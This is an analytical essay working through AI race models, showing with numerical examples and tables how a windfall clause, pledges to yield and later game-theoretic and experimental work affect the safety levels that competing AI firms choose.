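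Suppose two firms have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, both firms know this, and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.2 to the follower, while losing is worth 0.5s. The follower therefore accepts second place as long as s − 0.2 is no more than 0.5s, which is true when s is at most 0.4. The leader chooses 0.4, the follower chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

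Now suppose the winner must give half the prize to causes that both firms value as much as their own profits. Losing is then worth 0.75s to the follower, so it accepts second place until s reaches 0.8. The leader chooses 0.8, the follower chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Both firms are safer because the follower minds losing less, which lets the leader slow down without being overtaken.

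Knowing more can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The chance is 67% if everyone knows both capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own.

### Adding a windfall clause to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds two variables to this model. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. Donation enmity, written here as d, is how bad a firm thinks it is for the money to go to the chosen causes, again compared with a disaster. To the firm, a donation is as good as profit at d = 0 and worth nothing at d = 1.

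In the model, the firms first decide whether to sign, and the clause takes effect only if all of them do. They then choose their safety levels, one firm wins, and chance determines whether its AI causes a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner donates the pledged share. Firms can sign the clause "early", before anyone knows who is ahead, or "late", once everyone knows all the firms' capabilities. In the main version of the model, capabilities are public by the time the firms choose their safety levels.

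With a clause in force, the race is worth (1 − τd)s to the winner and [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]s to a loser, where s is the winner's safety. The table gives these values for the two firms above, with d = 0.2.

| Pledged share | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
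| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging about 65% of the prize, the smallest share that makes the race completely safe. Even after honoring the pledge, it more than doubles its expected payoff, because without the clause it would probably have caused a disaster and received nothing.

This result requires firms to care about the causes they fund, because a smaller prize alone does not produce it. If d = 1, the clause has no effect on safety, because it reduces what a firm gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster by the same proportion. A company interested only in profit would treat every donated dollar as lost, so it would have no reason to sign.

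### When a firm gains by signing

The condition for joining an early clause is simplest when firms pledge the whole prize. Nobody then gains by winning, so nobody cuts corners, and the outcome is worth 1 − d to every firm. Let E be what a firm expects from the race without a clause, averaged over all the capabilities the firms might turn out to have. A firm gains by joining if

1 − d > E

or, equivalently, if d is less than 1 − E. The more dangerous the race, the lower E is, and the more a firm can dislike the donations and still want to sign. The next table shows the result for e = 0.5 and μ = 2.

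| Number of firms | Chance of disaster without a clause | E | Highest d at which firms sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With three or more firms, the limit on d is higher than e. A firm might therefore sign even if it would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes. Stronger enmity and a lower μ also make firms more willing to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* nevertheless advises policymakers not to make the race more dangerous to encourage signing, because the negotiations might fail.

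For a late clause, the leader compares its safety without the clause, s₀, with what it would keep under it. If the clause makes the race fully safe, the leader gains when 1 − τd is greater than s₀. Whenever d is below 0.5 and the race is not already safe, some pledge meets this condition. According to the paper, firms seldom have a reason to abandon an early clause after learning one another's capabilities, although the leader might want to renegotiate it.

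That conclusion is too strong for a firm with a comfortable lead. A leader that has pledged everything will prefer no clause whenever s₀ exceeds 1 − d. With d = 0.2 and the other values used in the table, this happens in 64% of two-firm races and 33% of five-firm races. Most of these races would have been safe anyway, so letting the leader withdraw would add less than one percentage point to the overall chance of disaster, but the causes would lose the pledged money. The model therefore supports the clause better as a safety measure than as a way of sharing wealth.

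### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The pledges in the model are much larger than those O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Under their suggested brackets, a firm earning 2% of gross world product would donate about 10.5% of its profit. In the two-firm example with d = 0.2, a pledge of that size raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. Even a firm earning all of gross world product would donate 47%, less than the 65% needed to make that race safe.

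Outside investors, whom the model leaves out, would make a much larger pledge difficult. A founder might be happy to give away 65% of an enormous prize in return for a safer race. But investors who bought shares in the hope of that prize would want it themselves, and most have no say over which causes receive the money. The low values of d that make the clause attractive are plausible for some founders and researchers, but less so for an investor such as a pension fund.

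The model also assumes that firms cannot earn windfall profits without risking disaster. If they can, the clause costs them money without making them any safer. With two firms and d = 0.4, a firm expects 0.60 from a full pledge and 0.58 from the dangerous race, so it signs. If the same prize carried no risk, the firm would expect 0.75 without the clause and would refuse to sign. A company that expects its windfall to come from selling chips or office software could reasonably think its prize carries no such risk.

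The model has a single winner, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together. If several firms share the market, a firm loses less by coming second, which lowers e and makes the race safer. Sharing the market also makes a windfall less likely, so the clause is less useful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* leaves races with several winners for later research.

In the model, each firm is more willing to sign when there are more firms, but every firm must sign, so each additional firm can also block the clause. If each of six firms had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all six signing would be only 26%. Six large companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). A windfall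 clause would require much more of firms, and a rival in another country could block it by refusing to sign.

Finally, the winner in the model always pays. A real winner could try to avoid paying in the ways described earlier, and if its rivals expected that, they would race as if there were no clause.

### Signing alone

The race model also gives a firm some reason to sign without waiting for the others. If only the leader in the two-firm example pledges half the prize, again with d = 0.2, the follower minds losing less. The leader can then raise its safety from 0.40 to 0.57, and the value of the race to the leader rises from 0.40 to 0.51.

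This result depends on the pledge not slowing the leader down. If investors moved their money to the follower and the lead shrank from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.29, below where it started. The firms most willing to sign are probably the most careful ones, so the clause could handicap the competitors the public would most like to see win. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

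As a remedy, *FHI Report* suggests letting the company pay in shares instead of cash, so that it could sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim to the windfall than the distributor's. A former equity analyst who commented on the report objected that seniority gives investors priority only in a bankruptcy, when the company would owe nothing under the clause anyway.

A better answer is that signing has a low expected cost, at least at the proposed rates. A firm earning $2 trillion would donate about 7.8% of its profit, so even an investor who thought the firm's entire value came from that outcome should pay at most 7.8% less for its shares. If the firm was worth $1.25 trillion before signing and wanted to raise $20 billion, it would have to sell about 1.7% of itself instead of 1.6%. This answer would not work for a pledge of 65%. A clause cheap enough for one firm to sign without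 its competitors would therefore do little to slow the race to AGI.

Signing could also discourage investors. Directors should be less willing to sign when a windfall is close, so O'Keefe and colleagues treat a signature as evidence that they do not expect one soon. That might reassure a regulator, but it would be awkward for a company raising money on the promise of extraordinary profits.

The blog post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a clause could intensify the race if managers choose where the donations go. The winning chief executive would control a vast fund for favourite causes, and the losers would watch a rival spend it. A commenter on the post gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company and would receive 10% of its profits without a clause. If a clause took half the profits, the chief executive would receive 5% and direct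 another 50%, which some people would prefer.

In the two-firm example, suppose the pledge is half the prize, each firm values its own causes as much as profit, and each considers its rival's causes 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety then falls from 0.40 to 0.31, so the clause makes the race more dangerous. The post's remedy is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues propose distributors that are independent of the companies, which largely answers the objection if the companies actually give up control.

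### What later models change

Some newer work supports making the prize smaller. Gan's model, which uses illustrative numbers, has three laboratories that take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period of AI development when they race and 69 months under a common rule. Gan attributes the difference to the contest for the prize and to each laboratory bearing only part of the danger it creates. The contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 44% if the chance is 25%. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, which favours a clause that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

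Reducing the prize would not remove the other cause of racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players deploy AGI too early because neither counts the other's losses from a catastrophe, even when each fully counts its own.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that firms might slow down without any contract. In their model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can keep to a safe pace because it expects that going faster would prompt the other to start racing.

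How much a windfall clause helps may depend on how dangerous racing is. In one example, firms always end up racing when the effective hazard, a measure of that danger, is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or a safe pace. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival always raced. A windfall clause might therefore add little when firms already agree that the danger is extreme. It could be more useful when they think the danger is moderate, since they might otherwise get stuck in a race that neither wants.

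Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy is the greater problem when firms can respond to each other over time, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability usually makes the race more dangerous than if nobody knew anything. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies watch one another and adjust their plans every few months. It suggests that a clause would work better if outsiders could inspect unreleased AI systems.

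An experiment casts doubt on the prediction that firms cooperate more as the danger grows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

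Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses, and the players risked only their own winnings, so this is modest evidence about companies facing a shared disaster. But if executives behave similarly, a company that is falling behind may refuse to sign just when the model predicts it has the most to gain.

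### What the model implies for a pledge to yield

The race model also applies to a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Suppose three firms have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, with e = 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so its safety is 0.2. If the second firm stops, the nearest competitor is 0.2 behind and the leader's safety doubles to 0.4. If the second firm also helps raise the leader's capability by 0.1, safety rises to 0.6. The firm that yields is better off too, because it was going to lose anyway and the winner is now less likely to cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest encouraging teams to merge.

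Firms may even prefer this arrangement to a windfall clause. If two firms promise, before they know who is ahead, that the weaker one will stop, the winner has no reason to hurry. The race is then safe, and each firm can expect (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 when e = 0.5. A full windfall pledge is worth 1 − d, which is less than 0.75 if d is above 0.25. The comparison assumes that both firms can tell who is behind and a winner without competitors would take every precaution. But a real company would still want revenue, and its investors would want it to move quickly.

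The benefit also depends on how far behind the next competitor is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If one American laboratory yielded to another, the remaining leader could use some of that time for precautions, but a foreign laboratory might soon put it under the same pressure.

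Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite arrangement. In their safe equilibrium, the follower keeps racing while the leader, if it is not already too far ahead of safety research, slows down or pauses until the follower catches up. The two then advance together. No company has to give up its business for good, but the leader has to trust that the follower will slow down once it catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models competition between countries, and in that model a rival takes only about 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone.

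OpenAI's pledge to yield applies only to a rival that shares its values, which in the model means one towards which OpenAI has little enmity. But low enmity makes a race safer even without a pledge. If the second of the three firms above had an enmity of only 0.1 towards the leader, it would not cut corners to overtake the leader. The pledge would do more good if it covered a competent, careful rival that OpenAI disliked.
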